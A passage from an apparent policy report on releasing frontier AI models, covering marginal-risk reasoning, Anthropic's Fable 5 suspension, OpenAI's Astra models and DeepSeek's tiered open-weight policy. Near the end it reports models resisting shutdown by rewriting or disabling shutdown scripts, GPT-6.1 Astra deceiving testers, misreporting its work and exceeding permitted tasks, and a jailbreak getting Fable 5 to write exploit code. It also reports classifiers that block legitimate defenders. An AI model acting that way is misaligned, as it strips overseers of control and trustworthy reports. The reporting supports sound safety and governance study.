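OpenAI showed a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the method to SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It also answered their questions for an hour. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as highly urgent.

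One of the reviewers' recommendations led to a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, with questions that were not online. This appears to be the test on which gpt-oss clearly beat rival open models, so without the reviewers the release would have looked slightly safer than it was.

OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations from outside reviewers. The first was to let the model make several attempts at every test and keep the best, but OpenAI expected little gain from repeating them all. The second was to drop the test on published procedures from the risk thresholds because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that this would leave a major gap. The third concerned how to count refusals when comparing open and closed models. None of these decisions looks unreasonable, but OpenAI made them itself, and the reviewers could not delay the release. Transformer's *Can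 open-weight models ever be safe?* criticized the lack of external oversight, which is fair criticism of the decision, although outsiders did examine the method.

The tests could have missed some dangers. Wallace and colleagues say a real adversary might do better, partly because their tests used small training datasets and simple supporting software. The weights of gpt-oss stay the same, but people will also find better ways to train and use them, so a test from August 2025 can't establish the worst that someone could do with the model in 2027.

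### Working out marginal risk in six steps

OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier models because it could do so little after publication. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) provides the fullest method for estimating that risk. The method estimates how much an open model adds to the risk already posed by closed models and older technology, and the paper illustrates it with two kinds of misuse. The 25 co-authors included people from Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models.

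| Step | Finding flaws in software to attack | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, automate the search | People target acquaintances or public figures |
| Assess the existing risk | Automated tools are common, and an attacker needs only one flaw | Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 images |
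| Assess existing defenses | Companies run the same tools and pay people who report flaws | Platforms remove known images, but the software has spread widely |
| Look for added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Open models can be adapted to one person and need little skill; there are real victims |
| Judge how easily defenses can adapt | Defenders can use AI too, with better access to their own systems | Sites can remove specialized models, but nobody can recall the general ones |
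| State the uncertainty | Defenders must keep better tools and invest in using them | People will go on misusing old models whatever safeguards new ones have |

In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for the first threat and considerable for the second. The method is useful because it allows a separate verdict on open models for each threat and shows what is missing from an argument. Of seven earlier studies of misuse the team examined, six left at least one step incomplete.

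OpenAI's work on gpt-oss covers some of these steps much better than others. OpenAI specified an adversary, measured what the model adds and explained the limits of its measurements, but it wrote little about existing defenses, such as laboratory suppliers that check their customers, or how quickly those defenses could improve. It also compared gpt-oss mainly with other AI models, whereas Kapoor and colleagues would include a web search. That comparison might have made gpt-oss look more dangerous.

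Kapoor and colleagues did not present the method as a complete rule for releasing models. It leaves out the benefits of publishing and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

Their approach influenced US policy almost immediately. In July 2024, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, published a report on open weights in response to an order from President Biden (NTIA, 2024). It advised the government to watch for risks but not to restrict open weights "at this time". NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* left open the option of restricting some kinds of model later.

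NTIA's *Background* chapter counts a risk from open weights as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from closed weights, greater than the risk from other technology and smaller AI models, and additional to the risk from weights already published. The agency warned that releasing an unsafe model was not wise just because equally unsafe systems existed. It also noted that most research used models that were already public, so evidence for a restriction might arrive too late. OpenAI avoided that problem by testing gpt-oss before publishing it. But an unsafe model could still count as adding no marginal risk if equally unsafe weights were already public.

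### Ten small steps

If developers compare each release with the latest models, the baseline rises every time one of them publishes a riskier model. Suppose each new open model is 5% riskier than the one before, and every developer considers that increase small enough to publish. After *n* releases, the risk is 1.05^*n* times its starting level. It is 63% higher after ten releases and more than double after fifteen. A fixed limit of 50% above the starting level would have stopped the ninth release.

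Measurement error makes this worse. Some of OpenAI's scores were uncertain by several percentage points, so a model that looks level with its rivals may be slightly more capable. Over a series of such releases, capability could rise substantially without any developer measuring an increase.

Wallace and colleagues raise this objection to their own method and say developers should also consider absolute risk. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* warned that small additions to risk could eventually lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this process "risk creep".

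OpenAI first compared gpt-oss with the open model R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI added them to the comparison, found them competitive, and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The release looked safer because other developers had released models in the meantime, and those developers could now cite gpt-oss to make the same case for their own releases.

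Real risk can rise less steadily than in the 5% example. In September 2026 Anthropic's security researchers published a test, quoted by Willison, of whether models could take control of a vulnerable program. Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of trials. Its predecessor GLM-5.2 had never succeeded, while Anthropic's hosted Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6%. GLM-5.3 added nothing beyond what Mythos could already do, but it gave anyone with the hardware an ability they could not have got from GLM-5.2. A developer could truthfully report low marginal risk by choosing Mythos as the baseline.

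Takedowns do almost nothing to reverse the rise. If Moonshot deleted Kimi K2, people would still have copies, and the next developer could still argue that an equally capable model existed. A takedown mainly makes a model harder to find and less well supported, but tests like OpenAI's compare what models can do, not how many people can easily use them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore objects especially to comparing each open release with earlier ones, which it calls "a slippery slope".

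### If others have already published one

The usual reply is that withholding one model achieves little when equivalent models are available. If OpenAI had kept gpt-oss private, an attacker could have downloaded Kimi K2 instead. Legitimate users would have lost a model that runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a smaller version that runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes. Keeping the models private would also have prevented some safety research. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that models at roughly the current level reduce the risk of AI escaping human control, because outside researchers can retrain them and study their weights.

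This argument is persuasive for a single release if the rival models really are equivalent, but similar scores don't guarantee that. Wallace and colleagues admit that differences in how easily models can be fine-tuned, or how often they make things up, could make one more useful to an attacker than another. A well-known developer may also attract users who would never have tried its rivals' models. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* points out that some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users, so they can increase even if the new model is no more capable than existing ones.

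The reply is much weaker as a policy for every developer. OpenAI can cite Moonshot, Moonshot can cite Alibaba and Alibaba can cite OpenAI, so all of them can publish without anyone having decided that the total risk is acceptable. GovAI warns that one company's lower standards could lead many others to relax theirs at once. *Marginal risk is BS* objects on moral grounds that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a good excuse, but rarely when other people's lives are at stake. It criticizes the general acceptance of such reasoning rather than any single decision.

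### A limit that doesn't move

The simplest remedy is to compare every model with the same baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes one such baseline, a world with only the technology of 2023. It finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and recommends that developers state theirs. This would at least let readers add up the risk that each successive model adds.

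European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as the state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this principle to marginal risk. But the transport rule allows no increase in risk, so a series of new trains could not make the railway more dangerous. New trains also replace old ones, whereas a new open model adds to those already in circulation.

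gpt-oss also had to stay below OpenAI's High threshold, an absolute limit based on what a model enables people to do, regardless of what other models can do. Using both tests gave better grounds for release than using the marginal test alone. Still, OpenAI wrote the threshold, measured the model against it and could change it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no commonly adopted standard for when developers should publish advanced models, and proposes tiers of openness that depend on how well a developer has shown the model to be safe.

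Tse and colleagues would set the amount of testing by how a release compares with the best closed models. Open models that exceed them would get the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continued monitoring. That makes sense if time and money for testing are short, but as closed models improve, an open model that would have needed an audit last year may no longer need one.

Developers dislike fixed limits because a company that respects one may lose customers to a company that does not, and the harm may happen anyway. A fixed limit would also eventually block a release. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and said that safe releases would then probably need new methods, such as weights that resist harmful training. Without those methods, a developer will have to keep its model private or raise the limit.

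### How many developers publish their results

Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. Transformer reported that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Z.AI published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 in 2026. Z.AI did later work with Concordia AI on the framework by Tse and colleagues. There appears to be no full survey of which open-weight developers worldwide have tested maliciously fine-tuned versions of their models before release.

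The best available count covers safety testing in general, and only in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine large Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine had results by the day of release, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models, and the remaining 13 presumably had some disclosure that didn't meet its definition.

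SemiAnalysis counted specific results for a named model, on subjects such as harmful output, privacy or dangerous capabilities, but not general statements that a company had tested a model. This standard was low in one respect, because a simple refusal test would qualify even if the developer had not tried removing the safeguards first.

SemiAnalysis was also strict in not crediting a result for a company's main model to its other sizes and versions, as Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explained. By the same rule, OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning would count for gpt-oss-120b but not for gpt-oss-20b, which it did not fine-tune in this way. A company that released ten sizes of one model and tested only the largest would score 10%. The 857 models also included 116 research models, which may have had few users.

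The percentage is based only on published results, and companies may have tested many of the models privately. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI in July 2025 and rated nine of them medium risk. But most of its reported results were anonymous, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so people choosing a model could not use them.

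SemiAnalysis gave no comparable number for the United States, so the figure also doesn't show that Chinese developers publish less than American ones. Leading American companies have published safety reports for some of their major models, but nobody has applied the same count to every version they released. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to one American company (xAI), one Chinese company (DeepSeek) and one European company (Mistral). The figure also mixes hosted and open-weight models. SemiAnalysis recorded which models had public weights, so it could calculate a separate rate for them. That rate would show how often developers publish results for the models they cannot recall.

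## Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, 2026: limiting and withdrawing hosted models

A developer that keeps its weights private can still restrict or withdraw a model after releasing it. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 for every customer three days after launching it, and switched it back on about 18 days later. In September OpenAI gave users access to GPT-6 Astra in groups, then canceled the release of the next version. Neither company had to pursue copies hosted elsewhere. But each controlled only its own model, and many people dislike a few companies, and the government they answer to, deciding who may use the most capable systems.

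### From smaller models to smaller groups

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, each with a larger version that everyone could download on the same day. With a hosted model, the developer usually finishes one model and admits people to it group by group. It can also give each group different abilities by filtering some customers' requests more strictly than others'. In 2019 OpenAI used the time between stages mainly to look for misuse, whereas in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI used it largely to let defenders repair their software before attackers got a tool for breaking into it.

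Anthropic went furthest in limiting access with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 and did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The maintainers of OpenBSD and of two other programs had already fixed the flaws that Anthropic described. These findings were better evidence of danger than OpenAI had for GPT-2, because they did not depend on predicting what abusers might do. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a hash of the details. Once it publishes the details, anyone can compute their hash and confirm that Anthropic had them in April.

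Anthropic chose its first users by how many other people depended on their software. It admitted 11 partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million in free use. It later added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* listed more infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers as next to get access. Anthropic would not offer general access until it had safeguards that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built. Willison, who had no part in the project, thought the restriction was a reasonable trade-off.

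Anthropic planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first, an order similar to that of GPT-2's release. By June it thought it could serve the public and the specialists separately. On the same day, it launched Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted partners and Fable 5 for everyone. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had more safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests so that a slightly disguised harmful request would still fail.

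### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic launched the two models on Tuesday 9 June. It received an export control directive from the US government at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday. Export controls normally restrict sending goods or technology abroad, but US rules can also cover sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country. This order barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Although Anthropic controlled the servers, it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality as they used the models, so it turned both off for everyone.

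New sessions opened in the customer's default model or in Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that the order did not cover. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reported that Fable 5 sessions already under way ended with an error and that requests from customers' own software failed. Fable 5's weights still existed, but customers could not use them and had to choose a different model or wait. By contrast, people whose programs broke when Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 could point those programs to a mirror.

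The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak (a way past a model's safeguards) that made Fable 5 identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

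In its defense, Anthropic argued that Fable 5 added little marginal risk. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the order removed only what an attacker could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result, but it named the models, so others with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. The result covers only that one technique, and Anthropic had already said that somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

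On 26 June, the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, four days before it lifted the controls on Fable 5. The identity of these users was known. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passed the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also interrupted ordinary coding and debugging more often. Subscribers could at first use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and would later have to buy credits.

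Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. It described these promises as a mix of existing work and its own new proposals, so it's unclear whether officials had demanded any of them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

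Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted the law to set out a process with clear rules and technical evidence. It warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt almost all new releases, since no developer can prevent every jailbreak. Willison (2026) called the order "nuts". With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began drafting a scale that rates jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they need, and how easily someone could discover them. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. An agreed scale would have given the government and the company specific criteria to debate before the order was issued.

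### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI slowed its own release of Astra, announcing on 7 August that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in the model. Critical is the level above High, the threshold that gpt-oss had stayed below. The company expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

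OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that by 1 September the company had decided Astra did meet the Critical threshold. A model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In one test, Astra built an attack that broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

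OpenAI could release a model rated Critical if it judged that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough. On a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who tried ten unrelated jailbreaks, each with an 8.5% chance of working, would still have about a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915^10). OpenAI therefore also relied on classifiers, monitoring, and stricter limits for accounts it considered risky. These measures can make repeated attempts harder, which is an advantage over a downloaded model that an attacker can query in private as often as they like.

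OpenAI released Astra on two schedules, one for general use and a slower one for advanced cybersecurity work. On 3 September it opened the model to organizations in Daybreak, its access program for cybersecurity. Paying ChatGPT users and developers followed "over the coming days", according to OpenAI (quoted in 9to5Mac). Access for advanced cybersecurity work started with a small group of testers and continued with Daybreak Blue, a program for defenders. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses got access first so that they could deal with vulnerabilities.

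A few days is too little time for a business to fix much or for OpenAI to learn much about misuse. The slower sequence probably gave more protection, because ordinary customers got the model without its most dangerous abilities. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that customers disliked even the short wait and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized for it.

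OpenAI also stood to make money from restricted access. Fortune (2026) reported that the company considered sales to defenders a critical source of revenue. The restriction may still have been sincere, but the organizations that most need help with their security can't always pay for it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra stays inside

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October. Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. The model also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes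 turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

The model had also become better at finishing long tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the difficulty as a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. Giving trusted users access first would not have solved it, because the model could do something unauthorized even when an honest user gave it an ordinary task.

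OpenAI stopped the release before launch, so customers had built nothing on the new version that could stop working. The same was true of the 70-billion-parameter WizardLM-2, which Microsoft never uploaded. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further work and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

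OpenAI shelved a flagship model just before its annual developer conference. That must have been unwelcome, which suggests that the company took its standard seriously. But OpenAI also wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided when a later version was good enough.

### Theft, imitation and catching up

If somebody stole the weights of Mythos 5, Anthropic would be unable to withdraw the copies, as Meta was after the LLaMA leak, and the model would be much more dangerous. Canceling the thief's account would not help, because the thief could run the model without one. Developers have more reason to worry about such a theft when their models can break into well-protected systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation and the encryption of checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, among the precautions OpenAI took with Astra.

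A rival can distill a hosted model without its weights by training another model to imitate a very large number of its answers. The rival's model gains some of the original's ability for much less than the original cost to develop. Stanford's Alpaca was a small example, trained on material written by one of OpenAI's hosted models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused other AI companies of distilling Claude. Outsiders have difficulty judging such an accusation because the accuser holds the logs. A resemblance between two models proves little by itself, because the web contains a lot of text written by Claude and any developer may have collected some of it.

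A host can make distillation harder by checking who its customers are, limiting how much they can ask and looking for accounts that send prompts in bulk. Restricting access to Mythos also helps, because a rival without access can collect only Fable's answers, and the classifiers block most of the dangerous ones. The rival can still learn a good deal about programming from the rest, and a model that programs well already has some of the skills needed to find flaws in software.

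Other developers may also reach the same ability independently. In May 2026 the research organization Epoch AI put open models about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute put two leading open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. By these estimates, defenders who got Mythos Preview in April had until between August and November before anyone could download a similar model. GLM-5.3 came close behind Mythos Preview in Anthropic's September test, which fits this timing, though it is only one test.

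A few months of restricted access can be valuable if defenders use the time to repair flaws, because a repaired flaw in a browser stays repaired even after attackers get an equally good model. But the repair protects only people who install it, so a hospital whose equipment hasn't been updated for ten years gains little from the delay. Extending the restriction on Mythos Preview would not help the hospital either once an equivalent model is public.

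### Defenders who are refused

The same safeguards can also block the people they are meant to help. In July 2026, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards in an internal security test broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading American models, but those models' safeguards blocked the work. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, to investigate and contain the breach, according to SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, several days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

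A classifier can't easily distinguish an investigator from an attacker, because an investigator must examine the same malicious code that an attacker would want to write. Providers usually address this by checking who the user is. Since 6 October Anthropic has let security teams apply for three levels of access with fewer blocks, and OpenAI has its Daybreak programs. These would help a company that had applied before a breach. Providers also need a way to approve victims within hours, because a company that has just discovered a breach can't wait for an ordinary application review.

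Companies that do not apply may face growing restrictions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 with stricter safeguards and warned that these might hamper some vulnerability research and security testing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026).

Nvidia responded to the breach by forming an alliance with 36 other technology companies to share open models and defensive tools, arguing that defenders should "avoid single points of failure." This advice suits Nvidia's business, since it sells the processors that people use to run open models, but Hugging Face's experience supports it. However, GLM-5.2 would also help an attacker. Restricting hosted models more tightly than open ones can therefore leave honest defenders with the weaker tool while doing little to hinder attackers who ignore the rules.

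### Who controls access

Anthropic's first Mythos partners were mostly very large companies, which could search their own products for flaws months before smaller competitors got the same help. Anthropic can reply that repairing a flaw in Linux or a common browser benefits all its users, and that it gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It has also suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects. That would better answer the objection that the program favors large companies, because Anthropic now chooses the partners, who may also be its customers, suppliers or rivals.

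In late 2026, Anthropic still offered its newest Mythos model only to vetted organizations working on cybersecurity or the life sciences, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Everyone else got Fable 5.2, the same model with safeguards. This is a sensible compromise for most users, but a researcher whose application failed could not get Mythos 5.2 elsewhere, whereas a researcher whom Meta refused could have downloaded LLaMA by torrent within a week.

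The June suspension showed that governments can use this control too. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI and online safety, said it had affected customers in Britain and raised the question of technological sovereignty, a country's ability to rely on technology it controls. British users had no vote in electing the government that ordered the suspension, and Anthropic could not tell them exactly what the danger was. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* also asked who controls AI if access can disappear like this.

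One good reply to part of this objection is that a company has a commercial motive to play down flaws in its own product, so somebody else should be able to stop a dangerous release. Hosting also made the government's decision reversible. If the order was a mistake, users lost access for 18 days, and if the danger had been real, the order would have worked. Neither would be true of a model with public weights. These are good arguments for having such a power, but they don't justify using it through a letter that gives no specific reasons.

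Customers can partly protect themselves by testing a second model in advance and writing their software to work with either. Some companies already run open-weight models, mainly because they are cheaper. SAN names Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase, and reports savings of 60% to 90% compared with American alternatives. If a company keeps a model's files on its own servers, no foreign government or supplier can switch the model off remotely. Anthropic provided a substitute when it moved Fable 5's users to Opus 4.8, but an order covering all its models would have removed that option too.

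## DeepSeek's release policy and government rules on open weights, 2026

A company that wants a model nobody else can switch off needs a developer willing to publish the weights. By late 2026 most of the leading open-weight models came from China, and DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, had begun to limit what it would publish. On 3 December it released a summary of its policy on systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. DeepSeek plans to keep publishing weights in general, but it will hold back a model that matches the world's best models in a dangerous capability unless it can show a sufficient safety margin. The policy applies only to DeepSeek, which can change or drop it at any time. Governments can compel developers, but most of their powers also work much better before the weights are public.

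### Separate approval for hosting and for weights

DeepSeek offers its models through its own website and API and as downloads, mainly under the MIT License. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reported that each channel now needs its own approval, so DeepSeek can host a model without publishing it. For every model it plans to publish, DeepSeek will also run tests without the filters that protect its hosted service. In an evaluation from November, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% with them. The 40% figure is the relevant one for people who run the weights at home, because they don't get DeepSeek's filters.

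Removing the filters still makes for a mild test. ChinaTechNews describes DeepSeek removing external safeguards, whereas OpenAI also retrained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and then to be as dangerous as possible. A model that refuses a request in DeepSeek's tests might comply after a few minutes of fine-tuning.

The tests cover four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation such as large-scale deception, and loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself. DeepSeek measures what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards work, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, written for the business news service Yicai, 刘 (2026) explains that DeepSeek treats a model that can deceive people differently from one that is also inclined to. This distinction is more useful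 for a hosted model, whose behavior DeepSeek can keep monitoring, than for published weights. Users who have the weights can usually change a model's inclinations more easily than they can give it new abilities.

### Three tiers, set by comparison with other models

In each of the four areas, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones. It uses the result to place the model in one of three tiers.

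| Tier in a given area | How the model compares | Main conditions for publishing its weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or stronger than the strongest open-weight model, but weaker than the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased rollout, and approval by an ethics committee |
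| L3 | Level with or stronger than the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that confirms a recorded safety margin, and the committee's approval |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The analysis estimates how much risk would remain after all the safeguards and how far that is from the line. For L2, a phased rollout could mean hosting the model for some weeks, then publishing the weights only if nothing alarming happens.

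News reports differ on how strict the L3 rule is. According to a Bulgarian report, Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), DeepSeek writes that a release "may be stopped" without a safety margin, which would still allow the company to go ahead. Two Chinese reports, from 凤凰网 and 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, give a stricter rule, "不得进行开源权重发布" ("open-weight release must not take place"), unless the analysis confirms an internally recorded margin. Two reporters are unlikely to have chosen the same ten characters independently, so they probably copied them from the policy. The softer version may come from the English phrase "may not", which can mean either "must not" or "might not".

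DeepSeek rates each area separately because a model that is mediocre overall can still be excellent at one dangerous thing. All the scores in the following example are invented.

| Risk area | New model | Best open model | Best closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 70 | 55 | 70 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological | 40 | 52 | 68 | L1 |
| Manipulation | 45 | 50 | 61 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 41 | 58 | L1 |
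| Average | 46 | 50 | 64 | |

The new model is weaker on average than the best open one, so a rule based on overall scores would let DeepSeek publish it after the standard assessment. Under the actual policy, it is rated L3 for cyberattacks. Anyone who downloads the model also gets its hacking ability, so that rating alone determines what happens to the weights. DeepSeek could postpone the release, choose another version of the model or try to remove the dangerous ability. Antipov (2026) points out in *Даже DeepSeek испугалась собственных нейросетей. Самые мощные могут больше не увидеть свет* that DeepSeek could also offer the model only through its chat service or API.

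### What is left to judgement

DeepSeek has not given a number for the safety margin. It relies on expert judgement instead of fixed limits, and Actualno quotes it as saying that it does the same for the red lines. This is understandable, since nobody knows how to reliably quantify the chance that a model will help someone attack a power grid. But two careful committees could reach opposite decisions from the same test results.

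The comparison with other models depends on which models DeepSeek picks and how precisely it measures them, even though it looks more objective. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 came only two percentage points behind Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's September test. GLM-5.3 would be in L2 on that test if Mythos Preview were the closed reference, but measurement error could easily move it into L3. It would presumably be well inside L2 if the reference were GPT-6 Astra.

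DeepSeek may also have trouble testing the best closed models because, as a Chinese competitor, it would probably get only the filtered versions, which score lower on hacking. If DeepSeek used those scores as the reference, its own models would reach L3 sooner, which would err on the side of caution. If it used the unfiltered scores that its competitors publish, the same model might stay in L2.

Both boundaries also move up as other developers improve their models, the same weakness that affected the gpt-oss comparison. The red line should not move with competitors' progress, because it depends on harm, but DeepSeek requires a red-line analysis only from L2 upward. In a few years, a model as good at hacking as today's best closed models could fall into L1 just because another developer had published a better one. DeepSeek could then release it without comparing its risk with a red line. A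 rule against moving a model to a lower tier just because its competitors have improved would close this gap.

DeepSeek's AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee must approve any L2 or L3 release of weights. The committee's members, at least seven including a chair and two vice-chairs, come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. They can bring in outside experts. DeepSeek also keeps the people who evaluate a model separate from those who manage its release, and plans to review the policy at least once a year, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*.

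Like Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board, the committee can refuse a release, but it is unclear whether it will. Some of its members come from teams that build and sell the models, and the company chooses any outside members. 刘 doubted that companies would always keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The committee's first real test will come when DeepSeek badly wants to publish a model that a competitor has already matched.

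### What outsiders could check

DeepSeek has promised a model card with every general-purpose release, including the risks it evaluated and its reasons for publishing. It has not promised to publish the full analysis behind a safety margin, so readers will learn that a margin exists but may not learn how DeepSeek worked it out.

This is still an improvement on DeepSeek's earlier practice. In September 2025, Chow's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for frontier risks* cited an unnamed source who said the company had tested its models for such risks internally. That December, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticized the company because it did not appear to have done any safety tests before releasing its V3.2 model.

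Two outside groups examined DeepSeek's models in the autumn of 2026. DeepSeek commissioned one of the evaluations from Concordia AI, which published its findings on DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 on 25 November. Concordia AI also wrote, with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the framework that DeepSeek cites for its categories of red lines. An auditor should not normally work for a company that applies a standard the auditor helped write, although the unflattering 40% figure suggests that this did not make Concordia AI especially lenient.

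The Straits Times reported in *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* that Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash-1017 through the public API. Fangcun, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, had no DeepSeek funding or special access. The model did better than earlier V4 systems on several tests. When warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but an explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2%. The model often seemed to recognize that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

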